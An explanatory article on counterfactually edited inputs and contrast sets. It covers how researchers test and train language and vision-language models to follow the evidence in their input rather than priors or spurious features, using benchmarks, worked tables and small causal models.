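# Training models to follow evidence by editing their inputs

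## Evidence, priors and edited inputs

A machine-learning model can give the right answer because the input supports it, or because that answer is usually right. Researchers try to train models to rely on the input by using pairs of nearly identical inputs whose correct answers differ, so that only the edited part can explain the difference. They also use such pairs to test whether a model relies on the input.

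One such pair shows a puma, first in an ordinary image and then in a version where an image-generation model has added a fifth leg and left the rest much as it was. The model is asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about each image, and the correct answer is yes for the first and no for the second. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked questions like this of five vision-language models (language models that also take images as input), including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. All five scored 100% on the original images, but they averaged 25.11% on edited animals, logos, flags and other familiar subjects because they mostly answered yes to both versions.

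Newer models still have this fault. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, on counting parts such as ears, wheels and legs in 554 image pairs. Average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary images and 49.5% on edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

Perception errors explain only part of this. Accuracy on the edited images fell as the counts grew, but 77% of the errors gave exactly the usual count, whereas miscounting would have produced a wider spread of wrong answers. Vo and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could predict the number of legs from the output of the models' image encoders with 95.26% accuracy, so the encoders had captured the information but the models didn't use it in their answers.

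### Why ordinary training does not separate the two

The *evidence* is the part of the input that determines the correct answer, which in this example is the visible legs. The *prior* is what the model would answer without that part, from its training or from the question alone, which here is four. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, sort test images by whether the two agree. They agree for an ordinary puma, so you can't tell from a correct answer which one the model used. Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on the ordinary images of *CounterCount*, the best of all 16 models, but 47.5% on the edited ones, where the open-weight Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%.

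Training has the same difficulty. It adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. If evidence and prior both point to the correct answer, relying on either one lowers the loss. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for questions about documents in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*. If each question in the training data comes with a single document, then for every model that reads the document there is another that ignores it and has exactly the same loss. For each question, the second model outputs whatever the first one outputs after reading the document.

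Their toy model makes the point with numbers. A question has two possible answers, yes and no. The model's score for yes is *u* + *cv*, where *u* is the prior, *v* is the weight the model gives to the evidence, and *c* is +1 if the document supports yes and −1 if it supports no. The probability of yes is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Say the original document supports yes and training on it has brought the score to 4. Many models fit that description, and here are three of them:

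| Prior *u* | Evidence weight *v* | Loss on the original | Probability of yes, original | Probability of yes, edited to support no | Average loss over the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2.02 |

Training on the original document alone does not favor any row. Adding the edited document, with its own correct answer, gives the rows different losses. For any fixed *v* above zero, the loss over the pair is lowest when *u* is zero. A model that ignores the document has a loss of at least log 2, about 0.69, which it reaches by giving each answer a probability of one half.

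The proof shows that ordinary data permit the shortcut, not that a model will take it, and real datasets do repeat similar questions over different documents, which gives training some signal against the shortcut. Xu and colleagues trained a small model to answer questions about scientific papers by on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own answers and a larger one corrects them token by token. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 52.4%. But when they changed one decisive fact in each paper, accuracy on the edited papers was lower after training (39.2%) than before it (44.5%). Among the questions that each model had answered correctly before the edit, the share on which it kept the old answer afterwards rose from 20.1% to 35.8%. These two shares cover somewhat different questions, because the two models were not right about the same ones, but the accuracy comparison doesn't have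 this problem. The old answer gained 20 points in the quarter of questions where the model had most favoured it before training without seeing the paper, and 5 points in the quarter where the model had favoured it least.

### Two kinds of edit and two faults

A *counterfactual edit* is a small change to an input that changes its correct answer. An *answer-preserving edit* is a change that should leave the answer the same, such as a paraphrase or an extra paragraph about something else. A model can fail by ignoring the first kind of edit or by reacting to the second. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) calls these faults over-confidence and over-sensitivity, and gives the example of an over-confident model that keeps its answer when "America" becomes "Canada". *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading comprehension test with a separate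 subset for each fault, calls the first "over-stability". Its baseline models lost more accuracy on the over-stability subset than on the over-sensitivity subset.

A test that catches models ignoring their input can miss models that change their answers too readily, and vice versa. A model that ignored its input altogether would pass every answer-preserving test. In the distillation experiment, accuracy on paraphrased papers rose from 48.7% to 51.9%, nearly in step with accuracy on the originals, so a researcher who had tested only paraphrases would have seen only improvement. A model that changed its answer at any disturbance would always drop the old answer after a counterfactual edit, but often for a new wrong one. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) therefore classify answers to edited images as correct, prior-following or other.

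When the evidence is deleted, the model should say that the input does not settle the question. Distillation made the small model worse at this too, reducing how often it correctly declined to answer from 22.0% to 14.4%.

Much research on robustness concerns only edits that preserve the correct answer. An adversarial example, in the usual sense, is an input altered so that the model's answer changes although the correct answer does not. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) describe their contrast sets as almost the opposite of adversarial examples. A contrast set consists of test items together with close variants that mostly have a different correct answer.

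### Four tasks

In *sentiment classification*, the model decides whether a text, usually a film review, is favourable. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, include a review that calls a scene one of the worst in any sports movie and gives the film 3 stars out of 10. The edited copy replaces "worst" with "wildest" and 3 stars with 8, and the label changes from negative to positive.

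*Natural language inference* is the task of assigning one of three labels to a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, *contradiction* if it is definitely not true, and *neutral* if it might be true. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The premise entails that at least three people are on the dock, is neutral about whether she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and contradicts the claim that she is not taking money for any of the sticks.

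*Yes/no reading comprehension* pairs a passage with a question. If the passage reports that a new method improves accuracy, the answer to "Did the method help?" is yes. Replacing "improves" with "degrades" changes the answer to no. *Visual question answering* uses an image instead of a passage, as in the puma example.

### Spurious features and the blind test

The contradiction about the bamboo sticks contains the word "not". Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, the Stanford dataset that the example comes from, and negating something is a quick way to contradict it. Negation therefore predicts the label "contradiction" in SNLI but doesn't determine it. Such a feature is called a *spurious feature*, and it may stop predicting the label outside the training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton define spurious features causally, as those that can be changed without changing the label. For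 example, the beach in a photograph of a gull is spurious for the label "gull", because the bird would still be a gull if the background were a car park.

To find out how much of a dataset a model can get right from such features alone, researchers remove the evidence and measure the model's accuracy. This is the *blind test*, and the accuracy is the *blind score*. For natural language inference, they hide the premise, which should make it impossible to tell whether the hypothesis follows. Yet Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% on SNLI with a simple text classifier, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against about 35% for the constant guess. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test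 on ten datasets with a neural network and beat the constant guess on six. Blind scores must be compared with the constant guess because a score can be high just because one label is very common. On one of the ten datasets, the blind model and the constant guess both scored 85.27%.

These clues inflate the scores of models that are given the premise. The best of the three models that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, but 72.7% on the items that the blind classifier got wrong.

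Deleting the easy items is a poor remedy, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a clue to those labels instead. Editing avoids this by pairing the same hypothesis with several premises that give it different labels, so that no word in the hypothesis can predict the label. Changing who writes the data seems to help less than one might hope. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that labels can also be predicted from hypotheses written by language models.

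When images are withheld, models' accuracy varies widely between benchmarks. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, withheld the images from six widely used benchmarks and found that four frontier models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. They also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat both the frontier models and the radiologists on held-out questions. By contrast, in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), withholding the images reduced the accuracy of six open-weight models to roughly 1–9%.

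A high blind score shows that a model could do well on the benchmark without the evidence, but does not prove that it neglects the evidence when it has it. The score also depends on the prompt. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that there was no image and that it should guess than when they asked the question as if the image were there. Edited pairs are a more direct test, because both inputs contain the evidence and the model has to use it.

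### How far the sensitivity reaches

Suppose a model trains on passages and their negated copies, in which "improves" becomes "does not improve" and the answer changes from yes to no. Its developers could hope for three things. The model might handle negations in new passages from the same collection. It might handle *edit types* that it never trained on. An edit type is a class of edits that change the same kind of thing, and Xu and colleagues use six, including swapped entities, altered numbers and reversed comparisons. Or the model might do better on data from a different source, edited or not. Checking this is called an *out-of-distribution test*.

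A gain on one of these does not establish a gain on the others. The model could master the negations by learning that "not" in the passage means "no" in the answer, a new spurious feature that the edits introduce and that does not help when an edit changes a number. A gain on a new source could come from more varied training text, without the model becoming more sensitive to any edit. The mathematics above does not show that gains carry over either, because it covers only questions that have a pair, where the pair drives the prior to zero.

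Before any training on pairs, models are also more sensitive to some edits than to others. In Alzahrani and colleagues' images, models still gave the usual count 64–67% of the time when the edit had removed a part, but 22–36% of the time when it had added one. Averaging the two results would hide this large difference.

Training on edited copies predates the current models. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had an annotator highlight the phrases that justified the verdict of each film review, eight or nine per review on average. They made each "contrast" document by deleting one of these phrases, and required the classifier to be less sure of the contrast document than of the original. For a favourable review the condition is **w**·**x** − **w**·**v** ≥ μ, where **w** holds the classifier's weights, **x**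 and **v** represent the words of the original and of the contrast document, and μ is the margin. At the largest training size, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. This requirement is weaker than that of a counterfactual edit, because a favourable review is usually still favourable after one phrase is deleted.

In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) instead trained on answer-preserving edits. They added a copy of each training text with the gendered words swapped, so that "The doctor ran because he is late" also appeared with "she", and kept the labels. They called this counterfactual data augmentation. The similar term *counterfactually augmented data* means original examples plus edited copies whose labels do change. In a model that works out which words refer to the same person, the swaps reduced the difference in how strongly the model linked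 "he" and "she" to occupations by 66%, with no loss of accuracy. Lu and colleagues measured that difference with gender swaps much like the ones in the training data, whereas Zaidan and colleagues measured their gain on ordinary reviews from the same collection as their training data.

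## Contrast sets: testing whether answers change when the evidence does

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains the same spurious features, and adding more items from that source would not remove them. Gardner and colleagues instead kept existing test items from ten datasets and had experts write edited versions, most of which had a different correct answer. The datasets included film reviews, reading comprehension, grammatical analysis and statements about photographs.

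One item in NLVR2, a dataset of statements about pairs of photographs, has the true statement that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose are face to face in one image. The experts made four false versions of this item. In three they edited the statement, changing "chow dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three", or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored", and in the fourth they replaced a photograph. The wording hardly changes, so a model that uses only the wording will tend to give the same answer each time.

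### Contrast consistency

Gardner and colleagues call the original item, *x*, the *pivot*. Formally, a contrast set is a sample from {(*x*′, *y*′) | *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε}, where *x*′ is a nearby input with correct answer *y*′, *d* measures the distance between inputs, and ε is a small limit.

*Contrast consistency* is the share of sets in which the model gets every item right. The researchers count the pivot as one of the items, and a single mistake costs the model the whole set. Suppose a test has five passages, each with one original item and three edited ones, and a model makes four mistakes:

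| Set | Original | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 | All four right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | yes |
| B | right | wrong | right | right | no |
| C | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| D | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| E | right | right | wrong | right | no |

The model is right on 16 of 20 items, or 80%, including every original. It gets every item right in only one of the five sets, so its consistency is 20%. If all four mistakes had been in set E, item accuracy would still be 80%, but consistency would rise to 80%.

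Consistency also falls as sets get larger, even if the mistakes have nothing to do with the edits. If each answer had an independent 80% chance of being right, the model would get 64% of two-item sets fully right, but only 41% of four-item sets (0.8⁴). A consistency score well below the figure calculated this way suggests that the model often gets one version right and the other wrong, as it would if it gave the same answer to both.

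The models that Gardner and colleagues tested were at or near the best of their time, so the results are now history:

| Dataset | Task | Edits per set (average) | Score on originals | Score on edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Film reviews | 1.0 | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 4.8 | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| NLVR2 | Statements about two photographs | 2.1 | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
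| UD English | Grammatical analysis | 1.0 | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

BoolQ has the largest contrast sets of the four datasets but the second-highest consistency, because the mistakes clustered in the same sets. The model got about 98 edited items wrong, all in at most 29 of the 70 sets.

The grammar result is the clearest case of a model failing to change its answer after an edit. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser's accuracies on the two versions were 64.7% and 46.0%. If its two answers had been unrelated, multiplying these would give a consistency of about 30%, but the actual figure was 17.3%. Together, these three numbers imply that the parser got exactly one sentence right in 76% of the pairs. Since the phrase could reasonably attach in only two places,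 the parser usually chose the same place both times. The same parser scores 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, a standard test of parsing.

To check whether the edited items were simply harder, researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 originals and their edited versions on four of the datasets. On the film reviews, they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. On Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset about what pronouns and similar phrases refer to, their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so harder or noisier items may explain part of the model's 15-point drop there.

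### Who writes the edits, and what the model may see

Gardner and colleagues recommend that dataset creators write the edits themselves, because they know which abilities they wanted to test and this is hard to explain to crowd workers. For most of the datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand edits. The grammar edits took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allow a natural change of this kind.

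Experts also have to judge which inputs count as close, since the definition leaves *d* open. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a good reason not to expect a formula for it. The paper proves that a distance measure that always places inputs with the same correct answer closer together than inputs with different ones is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had the measure could classify a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

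The experts made their edits without a model in the loop. If annotators keep only the edits that fool one model, the resulting test targets that model's weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues think that even watching a model's answers while editing can bias the choice of edits, but they accept trying a few early edits on a model to see which phenomena are worth the effort.

They also did not train the models on matching contrast sets, because a model could learn new spurious features from the edits. A good score would then show little more than familiarity with those edits. This risk matters for anyone who trains on edited data, as Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton did with film reviews from the same collection.

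### What failure and success show

If a model fails on an edited item whose label is correct, its answers do not follow the evidence there. Success on edited items shows much less, because nobody can write every input close to the original item. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets, like ordinary test sets, have "only negative predictive power".

A model's score also depends on which types of edits the set contains. DROP is a reading comprehension dataset whose questions require arithmetic, sorting and counting. It is scored with F₁, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. On a sample of 100 DROP items edited by experts, the model scored 67.5 when the edit added a reasoning step to the question, 53.2 when it inverted a meaning (such as "shortest" to "longest"), and 47.3 when it changed the order of events.

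A model that fails a contrast set may still be able to use the evidence. Wang and colleagues put 16 worked examples into the prompt before asking about an edited image, some with answers that contradicted the prior. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B, a large open-weight model, rose by 27.2 points on edited images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The examples did not change the model's parameters, so the model already had much of the ability. On leg counting, though, accuracy on ordinary images fell by 6.3 points, so the examples did not simply make the model look more carefully.

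### The opposite of an adversarial example

Tramèr and colleagues define the ordinary adversarial example and its opposite side by side. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer, *O*(*x*) the correct answer, and *x*\* an altered input within distance ε of an input *x* that the model gets right:

| | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity adversarial example | *f*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*) | *O*(*x*\*) = *O*(*x*) |
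| Invariance adversarial example | *f*(*x*\*) = *f*(*x*) | *O*(*x*\*) ≠ *O*(*x*) |

Some edits in a contrast set change the correct label. A model that keeps its old answer on such an item has missed a change that matters, although the experts did not choose the item to fool it. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had already argued that neural networks make this mistake and also react to changes that don't matter.

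Defences against over-sensitivity can make a model more likely to keep its answer when the correct answer changes. Tramèr and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by changing 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5 while the model still answered 3. One of the models came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test images, it would keep the correct label if each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But changes of that size can turn one digit into another. When the researchers altered images by hand within the limit, the model agreed with human labellers on 12% of them, no better than chance. The guarantee still held because the model had kept its original answers, even though the correct ones had changed.

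### Edited programming problems, images and logic puzzles

Gardner and colleagues doubted that software could write most label-changing edits, because making such an edit requires knowing the new correct answer, which software usually couldn't work out unless it could already do the task. Three recent tests do use models to produce edits, and address this problem in different ways.

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) used 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Claude Sonnet 4 replaced one word at a time to change the task, for example "max" with "min". Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote programs for the edited problems. The researchers ran these programs on the tests for the original problems and did not establish new answers. A program that passed had probably solved the old task. Programs passed 46% of the time when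 the prompt kept the original function name and 34% of the time when a neutral name replaced it. Variants of the models that reason before answering did no better.

The researchers treat the remaining 54% as the share of programs that adapted to the edit, but this is a loose measure. A program can fail the old tests without solving the new task, and the models failed about 8–15% of the problems before any edit. Some edited tasks may also have been compatible with the old tests. The figures combine prompts with one to ten word changes, and pass rates fell as the number of changes grew. A function name that describes the old task is also part of the input, so a model that follows it is still using part of what it has read. A separate experiment gives clearer evidence of recall. The researchers deleted increasing amounts of the problem text, up to 90% by their account, but kept the function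 name, and 85% of the programs still passed.

For PriVE-Bench, Sun and colleagues specified two answers for each edited image, the one that the image supports and the one that the prior suggests. The benchmark has 1,469 edited images in five domains: missing object parts, counting, fashion logos, everyday objects, and brain scans in which the tumour region comes from a different type of scan. Its *prior-following error rate* is the share of all scored answers that match the prior and contradict the image:

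| Model | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, edited images | Prior-following errors | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | 0.9% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. GPT-5's accuracy at counting fell from 93.2% on the original images to 15.1% on the edited ones, and nearly all its errors followed the prior. On everyday objects, its accuracy rose from 72.6% to 85.1%. The test is deliberately severe, because the prompts mention the usual fact before asking the question, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning where they could. Giving GPT-5 an enlarged crop of the relevant region raised its accuracy by only 4.5 points, so the small size of the details was not the main difficulty.

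Logic problems allow a cleaner solution, because a conventional program can work out the new answer. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) translated problems into formal logic, changed one operator (for example "less than" to "greater than", or "or" to "and"), and ran a solver to find the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the affected sentence to match the changed operator. Human annotators accepted 89 of 90 sampled rewrites.

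The solver also found edits that preserve the answer, so the researchers could compare the two kinds. On FOLIO, a set of first-order logic problems, Gemma3-27B's accuracy rose by 3.6 points after answer-preserving edits and fell by 23.3 points after answer-changing edits. On puzzles about putting objects in order, it rose by 2.8 points after the first kind and fell by 13.0 after the second. Gemma3-27B was the largest model in this comparison, and the FOLIO drop was measured on only 50 answer-changing edits.

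Thatikonda and colleagues suggest the models may be relying on answers they have seen before. On FOLIO, Gemma3-27B gave the old answer to 27.5% of the problems whose answer had changed. Qwen3-4B lost almost as much accuracy (22.7 points) but gave the old answer only 15.9% of the time, so greater difficulty probably explains much of its drop. The researchers note that a new answer often requires quite different reasoning.

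Their answer-preserving edits also show why item-by-item comparison is useful. After one such edit, Gemma3-27B's overall accuracy on FOLIO barely changed (from 81.2% to 82.1%), but its answers to 16% of the edited problems switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### Newer models

All three tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models do not seem much better on images. Sonnet 5 scored 47.5% on the edited images in *CounterCount*, close to Claude Sonnet 4's score on PriVE-Bench, although the images and prompts differ. Alzahrani and colleagues also warned their 16 models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw, and average accuracy on edited images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Letting four open-weight models reason first added 3.8 points.

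In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 short logic questions with four reformulations each. They gave credit only when a model got all five versions right, the same rule as contrast consistency. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly and had a consistency of 86.6%. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini had the same accuracy on the originals but a consistency of only 60.3%. An older reasoning model, o4-mini, had a consistency of 96.9%.

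Most of these reformulations preserve the answer, so the gap mainly reflects over-sensitivity. Only one type, a simple negation, reverses yes and no, and GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the negated question right 94.6% of the time. It did much worse (72.4%) when "if P then Q" became "if not Q then not P", which means the same. More reasoning left GPT-5.4's consistency at 86.6% but changed which questions it got wrong. It did better on stacked negations, but on questions about "all" and "some" it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250.

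## Reviews and sentence pairs rewritten by crowd workers

Gardner and colleagues built their contrast sets for testing, so a few hundred expert edits per dataset were enough, but training takes thousands. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rewrite film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs so that their labels changed. The final datasets contain edits by 518 people.

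### The edits

The researchers left out the longest fifth of IMDb reviews and sampled 2,500 from the rest, half of them favourable. Two workers rewrote each review. They were told to make the opposite label correct, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. In a review of the film *Election*, a worker changed "highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating" to "highly expected and thoroughly mind numbing" and put "thriller-drama" in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. The researchers read every edit, rejected about 2%, and kept one edited copy of each review. The training set had 1,707 originals and 1,707 edited copies.

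When two workers edited the same review, their edits overlapped at only about a quarter of the word positions that either of them changed. An edited copy therefore shows one way to reverse the review's verdict and leaves many other relevant words unchanged.

For natural language inference, workers made four edited versions of each original pair. For each of the two labels that the pair did not already have, they made one version by changing only the hypothesis and another by changing only the premise. In one example, the premise that students are inside a lecture hall entails "Students are indoors". A worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which the premise contradicts. In another example, the premise describes a woman riding her bicycle in a competition and is neutral about the hypothesis "A tall person on a bike". A worker made the premise entail the hypothesis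 by adding that the competition was for people over seven feet tall. Three other workers checked each new label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. That left about 8,300 training pairs, including 1,666 originals.

In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to edit a review and about four to edit a sentence. The researchers paid $0.65 per edit and $0.15 per check, and spent $10,778 in all.

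### Results on original and edited text

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained five kinds of classifier on the reviews. The table gives the accuracy of two of them, a support vector machine (SVM) and BERT. The SVM is a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word in the review. BERT is a language model with 110 million parameters that Google released in 2018. Most of the experiments below used no model stronger than BERT or its 2019 successor, RoBERTa.

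| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, edited | BERT, originals | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

An SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones, and one trained only on edited reviews did almost as badly on originals. Training on both kinds fixed both failures, though accuracy on original reviews was up to two points lower than after training on 3,400 originals. Training on eleven times as many ordinary reviews did not have the same effect. BERT depended much less on the edits. It also learned to tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing,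 so the workers' edits leave recognisable traces.

On sentence pairs, BERT needed the edits more:

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 3,332 with edited premises | 50.6% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| 3,332 with edited hypotheses | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
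| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Models trained on the 8,300 mixed pairs scored ten points higher on edited premises than models trained on half a million ordinary pairs, but lower on edited hypotheses. Models trained only on edited premises were less accurate on edited hypotheses than models trained on the original pairs. This was an early sign that what a model learns from one kind of edit may not carry over to another.

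Pairs with edited premises are hard for a model that relies on the hypothesis. A neural network trained on all of SNLI but given only the hypotheses scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on pairs with edited premises, where guessing would give about a third. Each hypothesis appears twice among the edited pairs, with the two labels it did not have originally, and a classifier without the premise must give the same answer both times. If that answer was right for the original pair, it is wrong for both edited pairs; otherwise, it is right for one of them. The expected score is therefore (100 − 69)/2, or 15.5%.

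When the researchers trained the network on hypotheses from the mixed set, it labelled 44.0% of the original pairs correctly. Training on the same number of ordinary hypotheses gave 60.2%, and always guessing the most common label gave 34.7%. The remaining clues to the label must come from the edited hypotheses, because each of them appears with only one label. Each original hypothesis appears once with every label in the mixed set, so it can't be used to predict the label.

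Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton also tested their sentiment models on Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. Models trained on the 3,400 mixed reviews did better than models trained on 3,400 ordinary ones in 14 of 15 comparisons. On Amazon, BERT's accuracy was 85.1% with the mixed reviews and 80.0% with the ordinary ones, compared with 89.4% and 85.3% on Yelp, and 82.9% and 79.3% on Twitter.

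These test sets contained unequal numbers of favourable and unfavourable texts, which can exaggerate a difference between models that lean towards one label. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues balanced the labels and repeated the comparison with four models in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020). The largest gains shrank. For naive Bayes, a simple word-counting classifier, the mixed set's advantage on Amazon reviews fell from 15.7 points to 4.3. But the mixed set now gave the better result in all 12 comparisons, and its advantage for BERT on Twitter grew to 10 points.

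### Why editing should remove spurious features

The method is based on causal reasoning. Two things can occur together because one causes the other or because they share a cause. In the original reviews, "horror" was among the strongest predictors of an unfavourable verdict and "romantic" among those of a favourable one, although a horror film can be good. A worker who reverses the verdict has no reason to change the genre. Each horror review is therefore paired with a version that has the opposite label, so the word no longer predicts the verdict.

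Kaushik and colleagues work this out for a linear model with normally distributed variables. Let *x*₁ stand for the words that express an opinion, *x*₂ for the genre words, *y* for the verdict, and *z* for a hidden common cause of both kinds of word:

*x*₁ = *bz* + *u*₁  *x*₂ = *cz* + *u*₂  *y* = *ax*₁ + *u*ᵧ

The *u* terms are independent random variation, and only *x*₁ affects *y*. If the evidence, *x*₁, is observed without error, ordinary least-squares regression gives it the weight *a* and gives the genre, *x*₂, a weight of zero.

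Now suppose that the model sees *x*₁ only with added noise of variance *s*. The genre becomes useful because it carries information about *z*, and so about the true *x*₁. The weights are

β₁ = *aD* / (*D* + *sV*)  β₂ = *abcsσ*²(*z*) / (*D* + *sV*)

Here *σ*²(*z*) is the variance of *z*, *V* is the variance of *x*₂, and *D* is a positive number that depends on the other variances but not on the noise. If *a*, *b*, *c* and the variances of *z*, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are all 1, then *D* is 3 and *V* is 2. Without noise, the weights are 1 and 0. With *s* = 1, they are 0.6 and 0.2. With *s* = 4, they are 0.27 and 0.36, so the model relies more on the genre than on the opinion.

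Editing corresponds to setting *x*₁ by hand, regardless of *z*. This removes the correlation between *x*₁ and *x*₂, so the weight of *x*₂ falls to zero however noisy *x*₁ is. In the example with *s* = 1, the weights become 0.67 and 0 if *x*₁ keeps its variance.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents text imperfectly, which has an effect similar to noise even though the text itself is not noisy. They also analyse the reverse case, in which the writer's opinion causes the words. A model then uses the genre even without noise, and editing again breaks the link. They call the analysis speculative. They model the evidence as a single quantity that the worker controls completely, but the actual workers changed only some of the relevant words.

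### Replacing words with noise

The linear model makes a prediction that researchers can test. Noise in the words that workers edited should make a classifier rely more on spurious features and do worse on other sources. Noise in the unedited words should make it rely more on the evidence and do better there. Kaushik and colleagues replaced words in the 1,700 original training reviews with random ones:

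| Model and test source | No noise | All edited words replaced | All unedited words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Yelp | 79.9% | 51.5% | 81.4% |
| SVM, Amazon | 73.2% | 46.5% | 76.9% |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7% | 52.3% | 70.1% |
| BERT, Amazon | 76.2% | 56.1% | 61.8% |

As predicted, the SVM did better on other sources after every unedited word was removed from the reviews, although these words make up most of the text. BERT did not improve, perhaps because so little normal language was left.

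Replacing only 10% of the unedited words raised BERT's accuracy on Yelp slightly, to 85.4%. This is weak support for the theory, because some noise seems to have helped BERT wherever it was added, and noise in other places helped more. A saliency method was also used to estimate which words most influence a model's answer. With noise in 10% of the words it marked as important, BERT scored 88.3% on Yelp.

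For natural language inference, they used words that annotators had highlighted as decisive, and kept only sentence pairs labeled as entailment or contradiction. In a sample with similar numbers of highlighted and other words, replacing all the highlighted words reduced BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 74.1% to 54.6%, and replacing all the others reduced it to 61.9%. Noise in the highlighted words did more harm, as one would expect, but noise in the others did not improve accuracy on the new source.

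### The matched-budget objection

Adding edited copies to a dataset also makes it larger. To show that the edits themselves help, researchers need a *matched budget*, in which the edited and ordinary data are equal in number or cost. The out-of-distribution tests on reviews matched the number but not the cost, because IMDb already supplied 25,000 labelled training reviews, while each edited copy took a worker five minutes. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton did not report how the model trained on 19,000 ordinary reviews performed on Amazon, Yelp or Twitter.

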